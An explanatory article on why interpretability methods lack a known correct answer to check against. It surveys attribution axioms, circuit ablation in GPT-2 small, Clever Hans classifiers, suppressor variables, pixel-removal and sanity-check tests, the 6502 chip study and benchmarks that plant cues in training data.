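# Checking interpretability methods against a known answer: the missing ground truth and the synthetic models built to supply it

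## What is the ground truth that interpretability methods lack?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to find out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants are called weights. Engineers don't write the weights by hand. They choose a training procedure that adjusts them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The resulting model can sort photographs or continue sentences, but it includes no readable statement of how it does so. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), observes that people decide how such models learn but not what they learn.

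An interpretability method takes a trained model, usually with one or more inputs, and returns an explanation of how or why the model produces its outputs. Many such methods exist, and they often disagree. The ground truth they lack is the correct explanation, known independently of the method, to check their results against. Nobody has this for an ordinary trained model. Complaints about its absence date from before 2019, and researchers have since built datasets and models whose workings they know in advance, including language models whose weights a compiler generates directly from a program.

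### What a method takes in and gives back

Attribution methods give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), a network turns an input of *n* numbers into an output between 0 and 1, and an attribution is a list of *n* scores, one per number, measured against a neutral baseline such as an all-black image. For a photograph, the scores form a heat map, or saliency map, in which the influential pixels are bright. The simplest method, described in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), uses the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly.

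The recipe can fail on a function of one variable. Take f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit, although only x could have moved the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example to argue against plain gradients. The mistake is easy to see because the whole function fits on one line, unlike an image classifier.

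Other methods look inside the model, and most of that work concerns transformers, the network design behind language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers at each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. Attention layers, each made of several parallel attention heads, move information between positions, while MLP layers transform the numbers at each position separately. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the starting values plus the outputs of all the layers so far, so a researcher can study what a single component contributed.

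A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way to an output. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning that the activations shift in that direction when the property is present. A circuit is the subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour, and circuit discovery is the automatic search for that subset.

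In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out a circuit by hand in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues explained this behavior with 26 heads that carry out a three-step procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others steer attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

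The main tool for testing such a claim is ablation, which means replacing a component's activation and observing what changes. The replacement can be zero, an average, or the component's value on some other input. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, perhaps because later components depend on the average value being present. They switched to averages over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which remove the information about who is who and keep the rest. A faithfulness score measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the whole model's outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

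The 26 heads did fairly well on these tests but failed the most demanding ones. Some are backup heads, which copy the name only after the heads that normally do it are knocked out. The circuit includes no MLP layers because the study concentrated on attention, yet knocking out every MLP layer after the first left the model unable to do the task. There was no known correct list to check for whether the circuit should have 26 heads, or 20, or some of the MLP layers too.

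### Marking a classifier and marking an explanation

Checking a classifier is simpler than checking an explanation of its output. People label thousands of photographs "boat", "horse" or "car", the classifier gets the photographs without the labels, and someone counts the matches. Explanations come with no such labels, because a person who recognizes a boat in a photograph still can't tell from the photograph why a particular network called it a boat.

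*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, that is, true to the model's actual reasoning, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to test against. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) similarly notes that the true mechanism of a model trained on natural data is rarely available, and that finding it is arguably what the methods are for.

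People can judge an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it looks, but plausibility can mislead them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

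Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same explanation. This is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations, which they take as a sign that the field has not agreed on what to measure.

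### A boat and the water under it

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "boat", and the heat map for that decision lights up the water while the boat stays dark.

Perhaps the model relies on water, since most boats in photographs are afloat and training rewards any cue that works. Or perhaps the network responds to the hull, and the map is bright over the water only because of how the method works, just as the gradient in the one-variable example assigned no importance to the only input. Painting the water grey and running the classifier again may not show which explanation is right. If the "boat" score falls, the model may rely on water, or the score may have fallen because a hull on a grey slab resembles nothing in the training photographs. In the second case the perturbation has created an artefact, and the heat map may still be wrong. If the score holds steady, the model could still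 rely on water, because it might take smooth grey for a calm sea.

Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of could separate artefacts of the perturbation from faults in the model or the attribution method. Ablation inside a network has a similar problem. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the conditions in which the circuit runs, an effect that Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*

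The boat example has a real counterpart. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design based on statistics of small image patches. Both sorted photographs from a standard collection into the same twenty classes. For "boat", the neural network's heat maps highlighted the boat's outline, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the water at the bottom of the picture. When given a picture of a shipwreck on land, the neural network still found evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck, but the Fisher vector classifier found strong evidence against one and labelled the picture "aeroplane".

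That is good evidence that the classifier relies on water. The picture of the wreck has no water in it, and nobody had to edit it out. The wrong answer also comes from the classifier itself, so the evidence doesn't depend on the heat maps. But it is only one picture, and a wreck on land differs from a boat at sea in other ways too.

The same two classifiers gave a clearer case with horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, and the Fisher vector classifier had learned to rely on it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, that classifier's "horse" decision weakened, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The unusual look of an edited picture would not explain why the answer became "horse" in particular. The two classifiers had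 scored almost the same on ordinary test pictures of horses (80.5 and 81.6 out of 100 in average precision), so the difference could not be seen from their accuracy. However, a tag is small and easy to cut out or paste in, and most of what a network might rely on is harder to remove or add cleanly.

### Four things that have been called ground truth

Some of the disagreement about explanations is disagreement about what the correct answer would even be an answer to. At least four different things have gone by the name of ground truth:

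1. What people expect the model to use. For "boat", that is the boat.
2. What in the data predicts the label. In most photo collections, both the boat and the water do.
3. What the model's output depends on. For the Fisher vector classifier it was mainly the water, for the neural network the outline.
4. Which internal steps compute the output. Knowing that a classifier depends on water does not tell anyone how it detects water.

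An evaluator who draws a box around the boat and measures how much of the heat map falls inside is checking the map against human expectation. That test would reject a correct map of the Fisher vector classifier and accept a false one that highlights the hull. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human labels of this kind because an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and the labels record what the model should have done.

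A model may not use a feature that predicts the label well, as seems to have happened with the neural network and water. It may also depend on a feature that does not predict the label on its own. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-variable example, adapted here to boats. Let Y be the boat signal that the model must recover, let X₂ be the amount of haze, which is unrelated to whether a boat is there, and let X₁ be a contrast reading that haze lowers, so that X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear model adds the two, since X₁ + X₂ = Y, and so gives haze the same weight as contrast. Statisticians call a variable like haze a suppressor, and Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting and weather can act as suppressors in real image classification.

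Whether that model uses haze depends on what "use" means. If someone enters a different haze value and leaves the contrast reading alone, the output changes. But when real fog rolls in, contrast drops by as much as haze rises, so the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues conclude that phrases like "using a feature" need a definition before anyone can mark an explanation as correct, and that the definition should follow from the explanation's purpose.

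Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reach a similar view in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, which examines Shapley values, a rule from game theory used here to divide credit among input variables. They trained a linear model on health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but left out body mass index. One standard version of the rule still credited body mass index because it correlates with the variables the model was given. This credit is wrong as a description of the model, though reasonable as a description of the data. Chen and colleagues think each version of the rule is useful for different purposes. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model depends on, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares far more about the data than the model.

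Since many models fit the same data, the data alone cannot fix what a given model depends on. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a 2026 study, found in 93,510 comparisons that models whose predictions agree can differ widely in which features get the credit, above all when one is, say, a decision tree and the other a linear model. (*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measures this with attribution scores, so it inherits whatever is wrong with them.)

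Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adopt a natural measure of dependence: the model's output on the full input minus its output with one part removed. This measure doesn't specify how to remove the part or how to share credit when parts interact. For example, consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, gives all the credit to x₁, while a Shapley-style rule gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective, even though the function is fully known.

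An answer key for attribution cannot be used to check a circuit, because networks with the same outputs can have different internal steps. Suppose two networks give the same output for every possible photograph, but one has a single water detector and the other also has a spare that acts only if the main one fails, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to return identical scores for two such networks, so a method that meets this requirement cannot distinguish them. Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether explanations of internal steps have one objective ground truth at all.

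### What to ask of a built test case

To avoid these problems, a researcher might build the boat test case from scratch by pasting boats over grass as often as over water, training a classifier until it makes no mistakes, and supplying "the boat" as the ground truth.

The key is supposed to state what the model depends on, but the builder controlled only what predicts the label, so the key may be wrong or incomplete. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network with perfect accuracy may have learned something other than the intended features. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) criticizes keys of this type for assuming that a network cannot learn irrelevant objects. If the pasting left a faint edge around every boat and the classifier learned the edge, a method that found the edge would lose marks even though it was correct. A key can also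 be correct but leave something out, such as a spare detector.

Chaszczewicz warns that a method that succeeds on a dataset with known ground truth may not succeed on the real dataset of interest. Researchers can make sure they know the ground truth by setting the network's weights themselves, but *AttributionLab* cautions that testing only on designed networks may bias the evaluation. A method could fail on them because hand-set weights are peculiar, or succeed because they are unusually tidy. More control over the model makes the ground truth more certain but usually makes the model less like the ones people want explained.

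## Who said before 2019 that explanations could not be checked, and what did they use instead?

*Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and Varshney, 2016) lists 24 papers from a workshop held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York on 23 June 2016. Many present ways to make a particular kind of model readable, such as a recommender system or a large collection of decision trees. Three concern how to tell whether an explanation is right, but their complaints differ.

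### Lipton on what the word means

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) objected mainly that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it might have "a quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested the second.

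He also explained why accuracy, the usual score for a model, does not help check explanations. It is computed from only the model's predictions and the correct labels. People who also ask for an interpretation must want something the score leaves out, for instance assurance that a hiring program is ethical and legal, and such aims are hard to write as a formula.

Lipton wrote only briefly about correctness. European regulations were about to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and he listed as an open question how anyone could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing". One of his examples is a game-playing program whose moves are explained in words by a second model, which learns by imitating explanations that human players gave earlier. Those explanations are the ground truth for its training, but the second model could imitate them perfectly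 and still misdescribe how the program chose its move.

Lipton advised authors to define interpretability before claiming it and, for explanations produced after the fact, to state an objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it. He did not say where evidence of correctness would come from.

### A definition that needs the answer

*Interpretability in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia and Passerini, 2016) defines interpretability by comparison with the correct answer. A brain decoder is a classifier that predicts a person's mental state from a recording of brain activity. A linear decoder multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Neuroscientists draw the weights as a map of the brain, hoping to learn where and when the brain handles a task.

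Kia and Passerini assume that a unique true list of weights, Θ*, exists and is available. They train the decoder on *m* resampled versions of the data, which gives *m* lists of weights, and treat each list as an arrow in space. If α_j is the angle between the *j*th arrow and Θ*, the interpretability of the decoder is the average cosine:

η = (1/m) · (cos α₁ + cos α₂ + … + cos α_m)

A score of 1 means that every map points in the true direction.

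Their toy data have two measurements. Without noise, x₁ is 1.5 for one class and −1.5 for the other, while x₂ is always 0, so the true direction is (1, 0). They add noise that is correlated between the two measurements. The best linear classifier for the noisy data gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, so its direction is (1, 2), which has a cosine of about 0.45 with the true direction. x₂ contains nothing about the class, but it shares some of the noise in x₁, and the classifier can use it to cancel that noise. This makes x₂ a suppressor, like the haze in the boat example.

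Kia and Passerini trained classifiers with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero, and varied its strength. The classifier that predicted best scored 0.988 on prediction and 0.45 on interpretability. A much stronger penalty removed x₂, which raised interpretability to 1 and lowered the prediction score to 0.929. A researcher who chose a classifier by its predictions alone would therefore pick the one with the misleading weight map.

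The weights (1, 2) describe exactly what that classifier computes. The map is misleading only if it is read as showing which measurement carries the signal, which is what a neuroscientist wants to know. Θ* describes the brain rather than the classifier.

On the toy data, Kia and Passerini knew Θ* because they had written the rule that generated the classes. Real recordings are noisy, often have far more measurements than trials, and include many correlated measurements, so many different sets of weights fit them about equally well. Kia and Passerini accept that nobody can compute η exactly in practice. Anyone who already knew Θ* would also have little reason to train a decoder to find it.

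Kia (2016), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding*, splits η into reproducibility, which is how well maps from different samples of the data agree, and representativeness, which is how close the maps come to the truth, Θ*. Reproducibility can be measured without Θ*, but maps can agree and all be wrong. For magnetic recordings of the brain, Kia replaces Θ* with an approximation based on the brain's typical response to a stimulus, so the result depends on how good that approximation is.

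### People as the standard

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), also presented at the workshop, took its reference from people. It studied models that answer questions about pictures, such as "What game is being played?" Before answering, each model computes an attention map, a set of weights over the regions of the picture.

To get human maps for comparison, Das and colleagues showed paid workers a blurred picture with a question and had them rub with the mouse to sharpen the parts they needed to answer it. About 800 workers produced maps for nearly 60,000 picture-question pairs. As a check, other people answered the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. With the best version of the procedure, they were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% with the full picture, so the sharpened regions held most of what a person needs.

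The models' maps had a rank correlation of about 0.25 with the human ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Maps from different people had a correlation of 0.62 with each other. A program that predicts where people look in any picture, with no question asked, reached 0.50, higher than the models that had read the question. It did well mostly because people tend to look at the middle. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not favour the middle, the program's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best model's was 0.11.

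These numbers measure whether models and people attend to the same places, not whether a map correctly explains a model's answer. If a model answers "tennis" from the color of the court, its map should differ from a person's. The workers' maps, which Das and colleagues called ground truth, are ground truth only about the workers. Even for people there was no single right map. Any region that includes the cat is enough to answer "What animal is this?", and the smallest necessary region is hard to define because people can usually still answer with random pixels blacked out.

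Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave people a different role. (Been Kim had co-edited the workshop's proceedings.) They complained that evaluation relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it", and sorted the alternatives into three levels:

- **Application-grounded:** experts do their real job with the explanations, for example doctors making diagnoses, and researchers measure whether they do it better.
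- **Human-grounded:** ordinary people do a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from the input and the explanation.
- **Functionally grounded:** no people take part. Researchers use a measurable stand-in for quality, such as how few variables a model uses.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend the cheaper tests, which use a stand-in measure instead of people, mainly when experiments with people have already validated that measure. They leave open which measures suit which applications. To find out, they propose a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method and the measured performance in each cell, though they admit it would be expensive to fill.

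Even a full table would measure only whether explanations are useful, not whether they are correct. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would score well. Asking people to predict the model's output comes closer to testing correctness, since a false explanation should lead them to false predictions. But people can often guess the output from the input alone, and an explanation can help them predict it well while describing the wrong mechanism.

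### Removing pixels

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had already rejected human judgment as the standard. They believed they were the first to ask how to evaluate a heat map objectively. They argued that a heat map shows what the classifier bases its decision on, and need not match human intuition or even highlight the object. For a handwritten 3, a map that highlights the whole digit looks sensible but explains little, because the missing strokes are part of what distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

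Their test removes the regions that a heat map ranks highest and watches the classifier's score. It works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by the heat map.
2. Replace the top square with random pixels and record how far the score has dropped from its original value.
3. Do the same with the next square, leaving the earlier ones scrambled, and continue for 100 squares, or about 16% of the picture.
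4. Average the drops over all steps and all pictures.

A large average means the map ranked the influential squares first. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 pictures from each of three collections and repeated the scrambling ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They compared plain gradients, an older method called deconvolution, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total constant. LRP scored highest on all three collections.

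All five authors had helped to invent LRP. They point out that the test doesn't assume the constant total on which LRP is built. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't settle whether the test measures the right thing, and one of their own results gives reason to doubt that it does. The gradient maps did worse than a random ranking of squares on one collection of pictures, but better than random on another, at least for the first squares. Samek and colleagues explain that the classifier, which was the same both times, had been trained on pictures like those in the second collection, and that gradients are unreliable on unfamiliar pictures. But a picture with a hundred squares of random noise is also unfamiliar, so the classifier's response to it may be unreliable too.

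Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the score may drop only because the model saw nothing like the scrambled picture in training. The test also depends only on how a map ranks the squares, so two maps with the same ranking get the same mark even if one gives the top square nearly all the credit and the other spreads it almost evenly.

### Axioms in place of tests

Sundararajan and colleagues also doubted the test that draws a box around the object. In a picture of a cabbage butterfly, their own method had highlighted the leaf as well. That could be a mistake by the method, or the network might really use the leaf. Since no test they could devise separated a bad method from a bad model or from the effects of scrambling, they stopped looking for one and wrote down properties that any acceptable method must have. They treat two of these as fundamental:

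- **Sensitivity:** if an input and the baseline differ in a single variable and the outputs differ, that variable must get some credit.
- **Implementation Invariance:** if two networks give the same output for every input, the method must return the same scores for both.

Plain gradients violate Sensitivity, as the function that goes flat after x = 1 showed. Deconvolution violates it too. LRP satisfies Sensitivity but violates Implementation Invariance. It replaces true slopes with differences over a large step, and the chain rule, which keeps an ordinary gradient from depending on the internal steps, does not generally hold for such differences. So LRP won the pixel test but fails one of the axioms, and neither approach provides a way to decide which result should count for more.

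Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

credit for xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope of the output with respect to xᵢ along the line)

For the function that flattens out, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a credit of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the credits add up to the difference between the function's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

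Two methods can both satisfy the axioms and still divide the credit for min(x₁, x₂) differently. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller input, so the output equals x₁ and integrated gradients gives x₂ no credit.

The Shapley-style rule switches the inputs on one at a time instead. If x₁ goes first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ follows and raises it to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. x₁ gets all the credit in the other order, so each input gets ½ on average.

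Both rules satisfy Sensitivity and Implementation Invariance, and each has a sensible rationale. At the input (1, 3), only x₁ is holding the output down, yet neither variable could have raised it alone. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only method that treats interchangeable variables alike, but their proof covers only methods that follow a single path from baseline to input. It does not cover the Shapley-style rule, which averages over several paths. Much of this mathematics comes from economics, where it is used to divide the cost of a shared project among the participants. Several ways of dividing a cost can be fair, but an explanation of a network is supposed to be a matter of fact, and the axioms do not determine which rule's explanation is correct.

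The user also chooses the baseline, and that choice can change the result. If the baseline is an all-black image, a black pixel in the input already matches it, so the formula gives that pixel zero credit however much the network depends on its being black.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested only whether a map changes when the network does. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output end, and in another they trained networks on shuffled labels. Gradient maps changed substantially in both. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps after the weights were randomized, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Such a test can reject a method but cannot show that one is correct,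 because a wrong map can also change with the weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that failing the test need not be the method's fault, since a trained and a random network may both yield a map of a digit if the digit is the only thing in the picture. They trained a network on pairs of pictures in which only one decides the label, such as an espresso next to a baboon. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one, so it passed, as did plain gradients. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate the methods.

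### A chip that engineers already understand

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains, and Jonas and Kording (2017) tried a more direct way around it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Atari video game system. Engineers know how this chip works at every level, from single transistors up to the units that store and add numbers. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviors.

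They began with lesions, the neuroscientist's version of ablation. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game. These transistors belong to simple parts such as adders, which that game happened to need at that moment and the others did not, so it would be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

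The lesion results were accurate, since the game did fail to start. But it would be a mistake to infer from "the game needs this part" that "this part is for the game". Anyone who ablates an attention head and names it after the task that gets worse could make the same mistake. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum.

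Other methods also found real but unhelpful patterns. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of those the paper shows helps directly to set it. A statistical test of which regions influence which found some real connections, including the effect of the registers (small stores for numbers) on the accumulator, where results collect, but during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method that compresses all the activity into a few signals recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. A neuroscientist would be pleased to find either signal in a brain, but together they explain little about how the chip processes information.

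Jonas and Kording compared the results with what an engineering student learns about processors, without scoring them numerically, and judged that they fell well short. Their test also made failure more likely, because the simulation covered only the start of each game and nobody was playing. They acknowledged that a brain differs from a processor in many ways, so a method that fails on the chip might do better on neurons. But they argued that the chip is in most respects the easier case, because it is small, it behaves identically every time, and an experimenter can record or change anything in it. They therefore recommended that researchers validate methods on complex systems with known ground truth before trusting them on brains. They also mentioned artificial neural networks as another system that people were trying to reverse-engineer.

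### The missing answer moves into the title

Two papers from 2019 have "without ground truth" in their titles, but they give different reasons why it is missing. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, say it is missing because situations and users vary. An engineer working on a self-driving car may want a detailed explanation and the driver a short one, so no common set of correct explanations could serve both. This argument is about how well an explanation suits a particular person, since the detailed and short explanations could both be true of the car's software.

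Yang and colleagues propose judging explanations by three properties. Generalizability is how well the knowledge in an explanation carries over to new data, persuasibility is how well people understand and respond to it, and fidelity is how faithful it is to the model. Only fidelity would need a known answer to check against. They consider fidelity guaranteed for a model that consists of readable rules, because the explanation is the model. For explanations of an opaque model's individual decisions, they describe ablation and perturbation as the common measures, which again raises the problem with scrambled pictures.

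*Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* says the core challenge is that people usually cannot obtain a network's true explanation. It offers four measures that need no annotations. Among them, completeness is how much of the network's internal activity remains after masking the pixels that the attribution map credits least. Robustness is how stable the map is when part of the image is covered, and commonness is how far different methods agree. The paper concedes that methods can agree without reflecting the truth.

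The remaining measure, objectiveness, compares each map with Shapley values, which the paper estimates by sampling because exact ones would take far too long to compute. Shapley values are themselves one of the competing methods, but the paper treats them as the standard because they are the only scores that meet a certain list of desirable properties. As evidence that this standard doesn't simply favour methods related to it, the paper reports that LRP came out less biased than DeepSHAP, which was designed to approximate Shapley values. But the choice of standard still decides cases like min(x₁, x₂), where integrated gradients would score worse for giving x₁ all the credit, although Sundararajan and colleagues had found no objective reason to prefer the even split that Shapley values give.

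A more recent proposal of this kind, *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025), rejects both comparison with ideal explanations and tests of the model's sensitivity to important inputs, and proposes a new framework instead. By 2019, others had started to create the missing ground truth themselves, including Yang and Kim, who made a dataset by adding objects to pictures.

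## What happens when the correct answer is planted in the training data?

Researchers can create ground truth by putting a cue in the training data, such as a watermark on every picture of one class, and checking whether an explanation finds it. But the part of the input that carries information about the label can differ from the part the model uses, even in a model with only two weights.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, show this with an example that follows a 2014 paper led by Stefan Haufe. Each input x is a pair of numbers made from a signal y, which the model has to recover, and a distractor e, which is unrelated to y:

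x = y·(1, 0) + e·(1, 1)

The first number is therefore y + e and the second is e. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal, because (y + e) − e = y. If y = 0.5 and e = 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the output is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

Whether the second input matters depends on whether the question is about the data or the model. In the data, it contains no information about y, so someone who saw only the 2 could not guess y any better than before. But the model relies on it, and replacing the 2 with 0 would raise the output from 0.5 to 2.5.

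This makes it a suppressor, like the haze in the boat example. Kindermans and colleagues worked out that plain gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation all return the weights, (1, −1), whatever the input. The basic version of LRP multiplies each weight by its input and returns (2.5, −2), as does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Kindermans and colleagues consider (0.5, 0) correct, which is the weights multiplied by the signal alone. Both (2.5, −2) and (0.5, 0) add up to the output of 0.5, so you can't tell which is right by checking the total.

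The weights depend mostly on the distractor. If e entered the second input at double strength, the best weights would change to (1, −½), even though the signal had not moved. If the signal moved to the second input instead, the weights would only change sign, to (−1, 1). The weights alone therefore don't show where the signal is. Kindermans and colleagues find it by measuring how each input varies with the output across the data. In the example, the first input rises on average by 1 for each unit of y and the second does not change, which gives the direction (1, 0). They apply the same idea to each neuron in VGG16, a deep image classifier. The learned directions captured more of the information in each neuron's input than the weights did, which suggests that deep networks also use much of their weights to cancel distractors.

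### The case for each standard

Haufe and colleagues argue that explanations should be judged against the data, and they propose a minimum requirement called the statistical association property. Under this requirement, a method may assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the target the model is trained to predict. Gradients, LRP, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model around a single input) and the usual forms of Shapley values all violate it, because they can assign importance to suppressors.

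Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure has a baseline that changes with age, so a good model corrects for age. A doctor who sees age highlighted may wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease. A hiring model may have a weight on sex because it exploits sex, or because it removes the effect of sex from another variable. The same weights can do either, depending on how the inputs are related, so examining the model alone cannot show which is happening. Removing a suppressor also makes predictions worse, so the usual perturbation tests give higher scores to methods that highlight it.

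*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many methods failed to reject suppressors in synthetic data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) constructs cases in which the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature. It is less clear how often this misleads people in practice, and the 2021 paper notes that the effect is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between applications. Some researchers have adapted the data-based remedy to nonlinear models, as in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025).

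The argument for the other standard is that the weight of −1 is a fact about the model. If the sensor that measures e broke, every prediction would be wrong, and an engineer relying on an explanation of (0.5, 0) would have no warning. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know which features those are.

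Chen and colleagues think the choice between two versions of Shapley values depends on the purpose, and they compared the versions on one task of each kind. For the loan task, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then set each applicant's features to their average values, starting with the features given the most credit. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the order given by the version that follows the model. This result was almost guaranteed, because for this type of model, the credit that version gives a feature equals the change in the log odds of default from setting that feature to its average.

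For the biological task, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and planted the answer by simulating each patient's response to a drug as the sum of the measurements for 40 randomly chosen genes, plus noise. The version that follows the data found more of the 40 genes. The model used only a few genes from each correlated group, and this version also gave some credit to the others.

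Both sides agree on what the model computes and how the data arose, but they disagree about what an explanation is for. The answer keys below are mostly meant to describe a model. The test cases differ mainly in how their builders check that the model relies on the planted cue.

### Dogs in a bamboo forest

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasted them onto scenes from another. Each of ten objects appears in each of ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 pictures per pair. They trained two classifiers on the same 100,000 pictures, one to identify the object and the other to identify the scene.

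They then checked what each classifier relied on. Without the pasted objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is about chance, while the scene classifier's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene classifier fell to 9.8% and the object classifier did slightly better than before. So the objects clearly matter more to the object classifier. This doesn't determine how much credit an object should get in either one, so Yang and Kim scored only comparisons:

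- **Between models:** how much more credit an object gets in the object classifier than in the scene classifier.
- **Between inputs:** how often the scene classifier's map gives an object less credit than the piece of scene it covers.
- **Between equivalent inputs:** how often the credit in a region stays within 10% when they add a dog-like patch, adjusted so that the classifier's output hardly changes.

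Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer of a network, did well on all three tests. Plain gradients did well on the second and third but showed little contrast between models. Guided backpropagation hardly distinguished the models and kept highlighting the edges of the dog. On the third test, most methods, including integrated gradients, gave the added patch much more credit in over 80% of the pictures.

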